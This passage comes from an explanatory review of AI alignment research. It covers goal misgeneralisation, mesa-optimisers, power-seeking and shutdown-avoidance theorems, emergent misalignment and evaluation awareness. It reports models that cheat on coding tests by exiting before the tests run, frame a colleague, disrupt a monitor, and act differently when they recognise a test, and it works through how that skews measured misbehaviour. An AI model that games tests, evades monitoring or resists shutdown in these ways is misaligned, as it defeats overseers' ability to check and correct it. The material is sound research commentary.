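If such a pattern is useful for prediction, it is more than noise, but Buckner argues that it could still be an artefact. Lens flare in a photograph, for example, carries information about the light's position and brightness, but the lens produces it. He also describes the visual migraines he used to get when he cycled through a particular forest on sunny days. The jagged shape in his vision predicted the forest perfectly but was not part of it.

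Other patterns are real, but people can't perceive them. Many birds have an extra kind of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that looks plain and dark to people. A non-robust feature might be a real pattern, like these contrasts, or an artefact, like lens flare.

### How to tell them apart

Buckner proposes three approaches. The first is to study where artefacts come from. Early image generators, for example, produced faint checkerboard patterns, which engineers traced to a setting in the networks and learned to reduce. The second is triangulation, which means applying many different methods to the same data and placing more trust in features that keep appearing. The third is to intervene on a feature and see what else changes. Treating the migraine would not alter the forest, but if changing a pattern in a protein reliably changed how it folded, the pattern would probably be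 real.

Li and colleagues compared training methods as a kind of triangulation. Non-robust features did badly in the comparison, which suggests that at least some of them are closer to artefacts like lens flare than to real properties like the birds' colours.

The asthma pattern shows a limit of triangulation. The readable rules and the later transparent model both contained it, and Caruana thought the neural networks had probably learned it too. Different methods found the pattern because it is a real feature of the records. Only an intervention would directly show what happens to asthma patients who do not get intensive care, and Caruana notes that collecting such data would be unethical. The doctors could recognise the problem without an experiment because they already understood the disease and the hospital's policy, but they would have no such knowledge to rely on if nobody understood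 the signal.

The label "artefact" also depends on what people want. Buckner mentions that the director J. J. Abrams deliberately filled a *Star Trek* film with lens flare. Similarly, a network that detects a hospital's scanner is picking up an artefact if people want it to find pneumonia, but the right signal if they want it to sort images by scanner.

### Whether a system has a logic of its own

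People sometimes say that a black box follows its own logic, which is fair if they mean only that it consistently applies a different rule from the one people would use. The network that looked for beds did this, and its rule is easy to understand.

*Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* compares people with trained agents on small puzzle boards. The 2022 study trained a separate network on boards built from each abstract rule, then tested it on boards that had similar statistics but did not follow the rule. For some rules, the networks did at least as well on these boards as on boards that followed the rule. This suggests that they had learned the statistics that go with a rule instead of the rule itself.

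The claim that a system has "a logic of its own" goes beyond the evidence if it means that the system has its own standard of correctness. People supplied the training criterion in all of these cases, and a network that labels an elephant as a clock is wrong by that criterion too. The phrase also suggests a single, coherent way of thinking, but D'Amour and colleagues found that copies of a model trained with different random seeds often behave differently. Accurate records and a question slightly different from the doctors' are enough to explain why the networks in the pneumonia project rated asthma as low risk, without an alternative logic.

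### The case for shared concepts

Some researchers expect capable systems to end up with much the same concepts as people, because they think the world makes some concepts useful to almost any learner. John Wentworth calls this the natural abstraction hypothesis. Erik, Leon and Lawrence, in *Natural Abstractions*, summarise it as the claim that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions.

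Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions under which one agent's concept is guaranteed to translate into another's. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the connection between the observations with a hidden quantity Λ, which may be different for each agent. Alice's quantity is a "natural latent" if it meets two conditions:

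- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ gives no further information about X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: Alice can work out Λ from X₁ alone, and also from X₂ alone.

Temperature is an example. If X₁ and X₂ are the detailed states of two distant parts of a gas in equilibrium, either state is enough to work out the temperature, and nothing else about one state helps to predict the other.

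Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Alice's quantity meets both conditions and Bob's meets the first, Bob's quantity determines Alice's. Everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common must pass through Bob's quantity, and Alice's is something they have in common. Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no other kind of quantity has this guarantee. Bob might use X₁ itself as his hidden quantity, so Alice's must be recoverable from X₁ alone, and the same is true for X₂. If the conditions hold only approximately, the guarantee is also approximate.

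Each image in the artificial dataset of Tsipras and colleagues has 10,000 faint cues, and a single cue points to the right class only about 51% of the time. If each cue counts as a separate observation, the class therefore fails the redundancy condition. If the observations are instead two halves of the image with 5,000 cues each, either half reveals the class about 98% of the time, and the condition nearly holds. So the guarantee depends on how the agents divide what they observe, and the theorem assumes that they divide it the same way.

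The example also shows that a network can share a human concept while detecting it through signals people cannot perceive. It might have a concept of "cat" that translates well into the human one and still be vulnerable to an attack that reverses the cues it uses to recognise cats. So even if natural abstractions exist, networks could still rely on imperceptible signals.

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that natural latents do not always exist. As evidence that concepts often converge, they note that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already have narrowed down the possible meanings. But people share a biology, so this is weaker evidence about machines.

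### Whether models converge

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. It gives three reasons: fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are better able to find the best representation, and networks favour simple solutions. This preference for easy patterns also produces shortcuts, but Huh and colleagues expect shortcuts to become less useful as a model has to do more tasks.

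Huh and colleagues compared pairs of models by giving both the same items and checking which items each model represented as similar. If each model picks out the 10 nearest neighbours of a photograph and 2 of them are the same, the score for that photograph is 0.2. Among 78 vision models, those that could do more tasks agreed more with one another. The researchers also compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Better language models agreed more with the vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1. The researchers leave open whether this is strong or weak agreement.

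When the test uses 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions, two unrelated models would share about 0.01 of their neighbours by chance (10/1,023). This follows from a formula in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026). A score of 0.16 is therefore far above chance, but most of the neighbours still differ.

Gröger and colleagues found two problems with earlier comparisons. Models that represent each item with longer lists of numbers can score higher on some measures even if they have nothing in common. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models are more likely to match by chance. To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, repeated the whole comparison many times, and counted only agreement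 above a level that shuffled data rarely reached.

After this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one standard measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 on the nearest-neighbour measure. The paper concludes that models increasingly agree about which items are neighbours but not about how far apart the items are, and presents this as a refinement of the original hypothesis.

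Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that applying the correction to the best match across layers can itself remove the overall trend, so wider convergence remains possible. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast between them hard to interpret. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "overwhelming" but finds no consensus on what models are converging towards.

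*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns against mistaking spurious correlations for real representation. Two networks that both group X-rays by hospital would place mostly the same X-rays near each other, even if neither represented pneumonia. Networks can also share features that people do not see, so agreement between models does not guarantee agreement with people.

Even real agreement between models and people may simply result from how people train and design the models. Current models mostly learn from photographs that people took and text that people wrote, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that designers often aim for systems that resemble humans. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) adds that researchers have hardly studied convergence in models that predict the effects of actions. Those models are more relevant to systems that act in the world.

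If the possibility Buckner raises is common, the third premise becomes more worrying. People would see recommendations that look like move 37 and could not check whether those recommendations are more like the asthma rating. If the convergence view is right, people have a better chance of describing what a system relies on and spotting where it departs from what they want.

Convergence would not refute the premise, though, because the asthma case involved only concepts that doctors already had. Huh and colleagues also limit their hypothesis to systems that do many tasks well, and accept that special-purpose systems may work better with shortcuts. A program that only predicts the risk of pneumonia is one such system.

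## How a system's interests could come to differ from ours

The fourth premise is that hidden signals can shape a system's interests, or goals, meaning the outcomes it consistently tends to bring about. This definition does not assume that the system has feelings or desires, so even Samuel, who told Wiener that a machine has no will, could have accepted it.

A system more clearly has a goal if it keeps reaching the same outcome by different routes when its circumstances change than if it only has a stable tendency towards that outcome. A bottle cap has a stable tendency to keep water in a bottle, but a loose cap does not look for another way to hold the water. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the bottle cap to distinguish what people made a thing to do from what it works towards itself.

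In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tried to measure whether an agent on a small grid was pursuing a goal. They compared the explanation that it was heading for a particular square with the explanation that it was not heading anywhere. An agent that failed by going to the goal's old position after the goal had moved had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, while one that failed by getting stuck when it started from a new place had a probability of only 0.07. The calculation quickly becomes impractical for larger systems, so researchers usually have to judge from behaviour.

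### From a signal to a goal

A classifier that relies on the wrong signal produces a wrong label. An agent, which takes a series of actions, can also use a signal to decide where to go. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching the door of a maze. Every door in training is red, so the agent could learn to go to doors or to red things.

Training can't tell two goals apart if they earn the same reward in every training situation:

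- In training: E_train[R(π)] = E_train[R′(π)] for every policy π.
- In use: E_use[R(π)] ≠ E_use[R′(π)] for at least some policies.

A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions. R is the reward for the intended goal, R′ is the reward for the other goal, and E is the average total reward. In the maze, R is 1 for reaching a door and R′ is 1 for reaching something red. An agent that seeks red things scores 1 on both R and R′ in every training maze. In a maze with a blue door and a red chair, it goes to the chair and scores 1 on R′ but 0 on R.

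This is another case of underspecification, but here the models differ in where they go rather than in how they label a picture. When more than one goal fits the training, the goal an agent learns depends on which is easier for its network to learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time, so colour had mattered more than shape.

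### The agent that ran to the right

CoinRun is a simple video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to play it using reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and training strengthens the ones that lead to reward. The training levels varied a lot, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

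When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still handled the enemies and obstacles well, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. In training, reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end had both earned 10 points per level. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the agent got a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, which would earn about 5.9 points per level on average. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, so the trained agent probably got most of its coins by accident.

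To check whether the agent was running to the wall rather than to the right, Langosco and colleagues let it pass through the wall, and it kept going all 114 times it got there. This kind of agent also has a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and so guides the training of the part that chooses actions. The critic had learned a different substitute for the coin. It gave the highest value to being at the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference.

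The agent was much more likely to go for the coin when the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels, and randomizing its position in more levels helped further. The other variety in the levels had taught the agent to get past new obstacles, but it contained no information about whether the goal was the coin or the end of the level.

In another game, the agent earned a reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When there were instead twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed how many it was carrying. Keys had been useful only for earning rewards, but the agent kept pursuing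 them when extra keys could no longer earn any.

### Following a bad guide

One objection to treating shortcuts as dangerous, that systems relying on them break down when conditions change, is less reassuring for agents. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an existing agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, without knowing the order at the start. In training, a partner that knew the order was often there, and the agent learned to follow it, although the reward depended only on the agent's own visits to the spheres.

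The researchers then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following it and did far worse than if it had moved at random. Its past rewards were part of its input, so it had enough information to notice the mistake. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. An agent that does nothing usually scores 0 or 1 in this game, but the one that competently followed the wrong partner was penalized repeatedly.

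Goal misgeneralisation can also happen when the training data does distinguish the two goals. In another game, an agent earned a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it. Shields protected it but earned nothing. In the 25-step training games, monsters were almost always around, so going for shields was usually sensible. In 200-step games, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. It had never earned a reward for a shield, but confusing the two goals had barely lowered its score in short games. Agents trained on 100-step games did not have this problem.

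Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to show the effect, so the examples provide little evidence of how common it is. More varied training fixed several of the failures, but designers have to guess which kinds of variety will matter.

Another approach is to change what training optimises. Suppose one CoinRun level in 1,000 has a misplaced coin, and an agent that always runs right misses it. The agent still averages 9.99 points out of 10, so training on the average does little to correct it. Regret is the gap between what an agent earns and the most it could have earned. In that one level the regret is 10, so a method that minimises the worst regret would concentrate on it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that approximately maximising average reward allows goal misgeneralisation, but approximately minimising the worst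 expected regret does not. In its experiments on small grids, existing regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training, though they did not always find the ideal policy. Designers still have to include a situation in which the two goals require different behaviour.

### Systems that search for ways to reach a goal

The agent in CoinRun may have learned little more than a habit of moving right. Hubinger and colleagues were concerned instead with models that search through possible actions or plans for the ones that best achieve an objective represented inside them. They call such a model a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek for "below", because another optimiser, the training procedure, produced it. They call the model's internal objective the mesa-objective and the training criterion the base objective.

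They express the relationship between the two in a pair of equations:

θ* = argmax over θ of E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax over π of E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

The first equation means that training selects the parameters θ whose policy does best by the base objective, O_base. The second means that a model with parameters θ selects the policy that does best by its own objective, O_mesa. Training therefore selects for the model's behavior, regardless of which objective produced it.

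Hubinger and colleagues imagine a robot that is trained to clean floors but learns a different goal, or mesa-objective, of getting as much dust as possible into its vacuum cleaner. It cleans well as long as the floor is the easiest source of dust. If it discovers it can vacuum the soil in a potted plant, it will do that instead.

"Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems" also gives a reason training might produce a mesa-optimiser. Training can either build rules for each kind of situation into a model or build a general ability to search. Let P be the total effort available to training, N the number of situations that need different policies, x the amount of searching the model does for itself, and *f*(x) the effort needed to build that ability. The effort that goes into each situation is (P − *f*(x))/N + x.

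For example, if P is 1,000 and *f*(x) is 10x, training can go entirely into rules (x = 0) or entirely into search (x = 100). With 5 situations, rules provide 200 units per situation and search provides 100. With 100 situations, rules provide only 10 units per situation, while search still provides 100. Building a model that searches therefore becomes more worthwhile as the tasks become more varied. Varied training can prevent some kinds of goal misgeneralisation, but it may also make a mesa-optimiser more likely.

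Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. They wrote in 2019 that existing systems did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers and that nobody understood well when future systems would. Langosco and colleagues say their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimisation. Goal misgeneralisation can happen without it, so the fourth premise does not depend on this account.

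If a system's interests differ from ours, greater ability might make matters worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes an agent that plans with a model of the world and a model of what is rewarding. If its model of rewards is biased, improving its model of the world makes it better at pursuing the wrong goal.

The base objective may also be wrong, as in Wiener's bottle factory. Outer alignment means making the base objective match what people want, and inner alignment means making the mesa-objective match the base objective. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both can fail at once, when designers reward the wrong thing and the system then generalises badly from it.

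### Why different goals could lead to similar behaviour

Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) argue that agents with very different final goals would have reasons to do some of the same things, an idea called the instrumental convergence thesis. Almost any goal, even one that seems as harmless as running to the right, is easier to achieve with more resources, and an agent would find it hard to achieve its goal after being switched off. An agent that could foresee people changing its goal would also have a reason to prevent this, since after the change it would do less to achieve its present goal.

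*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a version of the idea that most goals give a system reason to avoid being shut down. In a simple case, an agent can go left, where it shuts down for good, or right, where it can reach any of three rooms and stay there. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to shutdown and the three rooms in 24 different orders. Shutdown gets the highest reward in only 6 of them, so going right is best in the other 18. With 999 rooms, shutdown would be best in only 1 of every 1,000 orders. The same reasoning applies to Pac-Man, where most ways of assigning rewards to final states make it best to avoid being eaten right away, even if those rewards are unrelated to the game's normal score.

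They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the most reward an agent can collect starting from state s, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. R(s) is the reward for starting in s, which the agent gets whatever it does. E averages over possible reward functions, and the factor in front keeps the result on the same scale for different values of γ. If rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, because the better of two random rewards is higher on average than a single one.

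The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The agent follows an optimal policy, which trained systems rarely do in complicated environments.
- The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can observe all of them.
- The environment has enough symmetry, so that the options on one side include a copy of those on the other.
- "Most" reward functions means most ways of rearranging the rewards, each counted equally. Designers do not choose rewards at random, and they can deliberately reward an agent for shutting down.

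The theorem also doesn't show that power-seeking agents would take power away from people, which Turner and colleagues leave as an open question. It covers shutdown but not an agent's resistance to having its goal changed. And an agent has no reason to avoid being switched off unless it can foresee it, which the CoinRun agent presumably can't.

### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that language models can acquire traits much broader than those shown in their training data. They further trained models on examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user, who had not asked for it. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment (described in Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026).

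According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the user had asked for insecure code for educational purposes, so insecure code alone does not explain it. The models seem to have picked up a signal about what kind of assistant would provide such code without warning the user.

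Researchers disagree about why such narrow data has such broad effects. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites studies that found features inside models corresponding to a persona and showed that these features cause emergent misalignment. It also cites evidence that broad misalignment is easier for a model to learn than misbehavior limited to the narrow task. Even training on data that looks harmless, such as outdated names for birds, can unexpectedly change the identity a model adopts.

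In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the training schedule to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but stayed better aligned, and found no strong example. They could also use the model's activations from before the narrow training to predict how misaligned its answers to particular questions would become. The misalignment therefore seems to depend on associations the model already had. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) similarly examines whether the generalisation is surprising from the original model's perspective.

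Measurements of misalignment are less reliable than the prominent examples suggest. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that using a different judge or threshold to score the same answers can substantially change the measured rate. The usual measure also doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

Another objection, which *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* attributes to Minder and colleagues, is that training only on narrow data is unrealistic and that researchers should mix in harmless data. When Dubiński and colleagues did this, the misalignment seemed to disappear. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so less than 2.1% of the time.

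The researchers then asked the same questions with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, which made the questions look more like the coding examples. After training on a mixture with 20% insecure code, GPT-4o now gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2%. With 90% insecure code, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%.

The cue could also be a topic. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, including one from someone who was bored on a road trip. When the person was bored on a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

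Other remedies had similar limits. Models trained on insecure code were trained further on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, but they still gave misaligned answers to questions with a coding cue. A third method, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behaviour acceptable, such as a statement that cheating on a coding task is allowed. This prevented misalignment on ordinary questions, but misalignment could return when a prompt included that instruction or an innocent one of similar form, even one with the opposite meaning. Misalignment was generally lower, though not zero, when the training examples came from the model itself or included written reasoning.

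The remedies may still be worth using, since they often reduced misalignment even when the cue was present. But a developer who tested the system only with ordinary questions could wrongly conclude that the problem was gone.

### Learning to cheat on coding tasks

In those experiments, researchers chose the bad examples. A model can learn bad behaviour more naturally through reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the training criterion instead of doing the task, as the agent that nudged the pinball table did. In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to hack the company's own coding tasks also became misaligned on unrelated tests.

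Outsiders could not check this directly because they did not have Anthropic's models or training tasks. For *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with four open models at the UK AI Security Institute in 2026. They rewarded the models for programs that passed a set of tests, but left flaws that allowed three kinds of cheating. One was to end the program with a success code before the tests ran.

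In some runs, the models' instructions described these tricks and prohibited using them. In others, the models had learned about the tricks earlier from about 70,000 artificial documents, such as news articles and blog posts. When the instructions described the tricks, all four models learned to cheat in most versions of the training. With only the documents, the two Olmo models learned to cheat but the two GPT-OSS models did not.

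The table shows some of the runs with the most misalignment. The average also includes tests that are not listed.

| Model | Source of the tricks | Average misalignment | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor | Betley and colleagues' questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Documents | 12.8% | 65% | 4% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 32B | Documents | 6.3% | 25% | 9% | 2.1% |
| Olmo 32B | Instructions | 6.4% | 27% | 7% | 1.2% |
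| GPT-OSS 20B | Instructions | 4.1% | 4% | 18% | 1.3% |

The results varied greatly between tests, and most of the increase in the Olmo models' misalignment came from the test about framing a colleague. Golechha and colleagues compared the models with controls that had the same training but no opportunity to cheat. Among the models that had learned from documents, the increase was clear for Olmo 32B but less clear for Olmo 7B, whose control had also become slightly misaligned. When the researchers combined the documents with the instructions, GPT-OSS 120B learned to cheat but became less misaligned.

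They also found that two of the four models became more misaligned after reading the documents, before any reinforcement learning. MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen this in their models. Some of the misalignment may therefore come from reading about cheating rather than being rewarded for it. Inoculation prompting did not clearly help, although Anthropic had reported better results with it.

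Rewarding a model for cheating can make it misbehave elsewhere, but this does not happen reliably in open models. The experiments are also better evidence of a tendency to behave badly than of a particular goal, because a model that frames a colleague in one test and answers a question offensively in another is not necessarily pursuing the same goal in both.

### The strongest case and its critics

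In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a sufficiently capable AI built with current methods would almost certainly end up with goals that conflict with human survival. Their main analogy is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes. Humans ended up with tastes that had helped them do this, such as a taste for sweet food, and then invented sweeteners with almost no calories. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to give an AI similarly strange preferences, which the AI could satisfy in new ways once it was capable enough. They think few of the preferences it might have would be best satisfied by a world with people in it.

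The analogy with evolution shows that selection for one thing can produce minds that pursue another. Hubinger and colleagues use it too, but caution that it would not survive intense scrutiny. They point out that evolution shapes a brain only indirectly, through DNA, while training adjusts a network's parameters directly. Early humans also could not have known about genes, let alone wanted to spread them, but a language model's training text contains extensive discussion of what people want. This makes human goals much easier for a model to learn than genetic fitness was for early humans, though it does not guarantee that the model will adopt them.

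In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alexander Turner, who led the work on power-seeking, argues that reward only strengthens the computations that led to it. An agent rewarded for reaching a coin might come to seek coins, or to run right, without caring about the reward. Turner therefore questions the common assumption that an agent trained with rewards will come to want reward, and so will try to seize control of whatever provides it. The agent that followed the wrong partner supports his view, because it could see its rewards falling and did not change course.

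If a trained agent need not seek its reward, one route to disaster is less likely. This hardly counts against the fourth premise, because designers then can't infer the agent's goals from the reward they chose. It does make the theorem about power less applicable to real systems, because the theorem describes agents that maximise a reward function, and training may not produce them.

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope dispute an argument by Hubinger and colleagues that when many objectives would produce equally good results in training, most of the models that do well will have an unintended one. They reply that a similar argument would prove that neural networks cannot generalise at all. There are over a million ways to sort 20 new photographs into cats and dogs, and only one is completely right. A network could fit its training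 photographs perfectly and then sort the new ones in any of these ways, yet trained networks do far better than chance. The outcome depends on which solutions training favours, and counting the solutions doesn't reveal this.

This is a good objection to any claim that misaligned goals are nearly certain because there are so many of them. It also applies to treating the theorem about power as a forecast, since the theorem counts every arrangement of rewards equally. But it does not show that training favours the goals people intend. In CoinRun, training favoured running right because of a coincidence in the levels and what the agent found easy to learn. The fourth premise is only that training can favour unintended goals, which the experiments with game agents establish. How often this happens in large models is still unknown.

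Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network contains a separate goal that could be right or wrong. They see a goal as a convenient description of many learned habits. The CoinRun agent fits this view quite well, since its critic assigned value to the wall while the agent ran through it. So do language models, which Dubiński and colleagues found can seem to have completely different characters depending on small cues in the prompt. Such a system would have difficulty carrying out a long plan against its developers, because its behaviour might change whenever the cues did.

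However, a system's tendencies can be more or less stable, and developers who train agents for longer tasks are likely to favour ones that keep working towards the same result. A tendency can also cause harm without being permanent or general. The model trained on recipes gave bad advice only when a question related to fish or the sea, so its developers would have had to think of asking about something like fishing trips to discover the problem.

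## Signals that tell a model it is being tested

People who cannot read a model's internals usually decide whether to trust it by testing it. They give it sample tasks, count how often it misbehaves and assume it will misbehave about as often in real use. That assumption is reasonable if the things that affect the model's behaviour are about as common in the tests as in real use. The model that gave bad advice about fishing trips shows how it can fail. If a model's behaviour depended on a cue that appeared in most tests but rarely in real use, running more tests of the same kind would not help.

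Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell, from cues in its input, that it is being tested. Tests of language models contain many possible cues, such as a rigid multiple-choice layout, invented company names or a password left in view as bait. The term does not imply consciousness. As with shortcuts, a model can learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it to.

A model that recognises a test may not say so, and may not behave differently because of it. It may mention that a task could be a test and then carry on as if it were real, or it may change its behaviour without ever mentioning the test.

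### How far a test can mislead

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the cases it judges to be real and 1% of the cases it judges to be tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%. If it also mistakes 5% of real cases for tests, the rate in use is 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 10% = 9.55%, more than three times as high.

More generally, let *r* be the share of tests that the model takes as tests and *f* the share of real cases that it takes as tests. Then:

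measured rate − rate in use = (*r* − *f*) × (misbehaviour in perceived tests − misbehaviour in perceived real cases)

Here the gap is 0.75 × (1% − 10%), or −6.75 percentage points. It is zero if either factor is zero, so a model that spots every test but behaves the same way regardless produces no gap.

The formula also shows that the measured rate of misbehaviour can improve when the rate in use does not. If the next version of the model recognises 90% of tests and is otherwise identical, the measured rate falls from 2.8% to 1.9%, while the rate in use stays at 9.55%. Testing can also overstate misbehaviour. A model that misbehaves in 10% of perceived tests, because nothing real seems to be at stake, and in 1% of perceived real cases would have a measured rate of 8.2% and a rate in use of 1.45%.

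### Recognising a test

Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of evaluation awareness in 2025. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Needham's team gathered 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine leading models whether each came from a test or from real use. The team measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work. People scored 0.92 overall.

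Li and colleagues updated the measurement with 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They used 20 questions, 16 of them new. Some were indirect, such as whether a subtly wrong answer would be likely to harm anyone. For each model they picked the set of up to five questions that worked best, because questions that work well for one model can produce results no better than chance for another. The AUC of 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older models.

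Some of this apparent skill has little to do with tests. When six models judged transcripts of real coding work, all of them rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 the most realistic. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in realism scores, when it should have explained none.

Format can mislead as well. A student may paste a multiple-choice question into a chatbot, and a tester may write casually. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) therefore separated format from purpose by putting both test prompts and ordinary requests in both test-like and casual styles. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) applied this design to open models. On ordinary transcripts, the best of 37 models had an AUC of 0.714. On the controlled prompts, the highest AUC was only 0.622, and several models that had seemed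 fairly good did no better than chance because they classified almost anything in a test format as a test.

Nayan and colleagues studied models with at most 32 billion parameters, so their results may not apply to the largest ones. Whether a model recognises tests by their purpose or by their layout also makes little difference to testers. If most tests share a layout that is rare in real use, a model that reacts to the layout will still behave differently in tests.

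Asking a model directly whether it is being tested probably overstates what it would notice unprompted. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound because, they argue, a model that cannot spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one on its own. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which they say nobody has tested.

### Mentioning a test

Models sometimes mention, unprompted, that they might be being tested. In 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus wrote during a retrieval task that something might have been "inserted as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". Li and colleagues also cite a finding by Apollo Research, which tests AI models, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about evaluations in up to a third of its runs in tests for scheming.

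Training can make such remarks more common. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. They also cite a 2026 finding by Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya that reinforcement learning aimed purely at capabilities led OpenAI's o3 to reason about how it would be graded. This is what we would expect from the second premise, since working out what a grader wants can help a model score well.

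In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute counted how often models mentioned that they might be in a test. The models worked in simulations as research assistants inside an AI company and had opportunities to sabotage safety research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility in 26.5% of cases without written reasoning and 36.3% with it, compared with 12.7% and 17.1% for an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers could not see its reasoning. Models that mentioned a test often went on to do the task and later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real, so a mention did not necessarily reflect a firm belief.

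Reports on newer models mostly describe higher rates of evaluation awareness. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced it significantly more than the company's earlier models. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a commentary on that model's system card (the report a developer publishes with a model), also notes an increase, although one of Anthropic's measures, which the company thought was wrong, showed a decrease. The news site Forkast reports that Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. These figures come from different tests, so they do not establish a trend across companies.

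*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites an Anthropic system card in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

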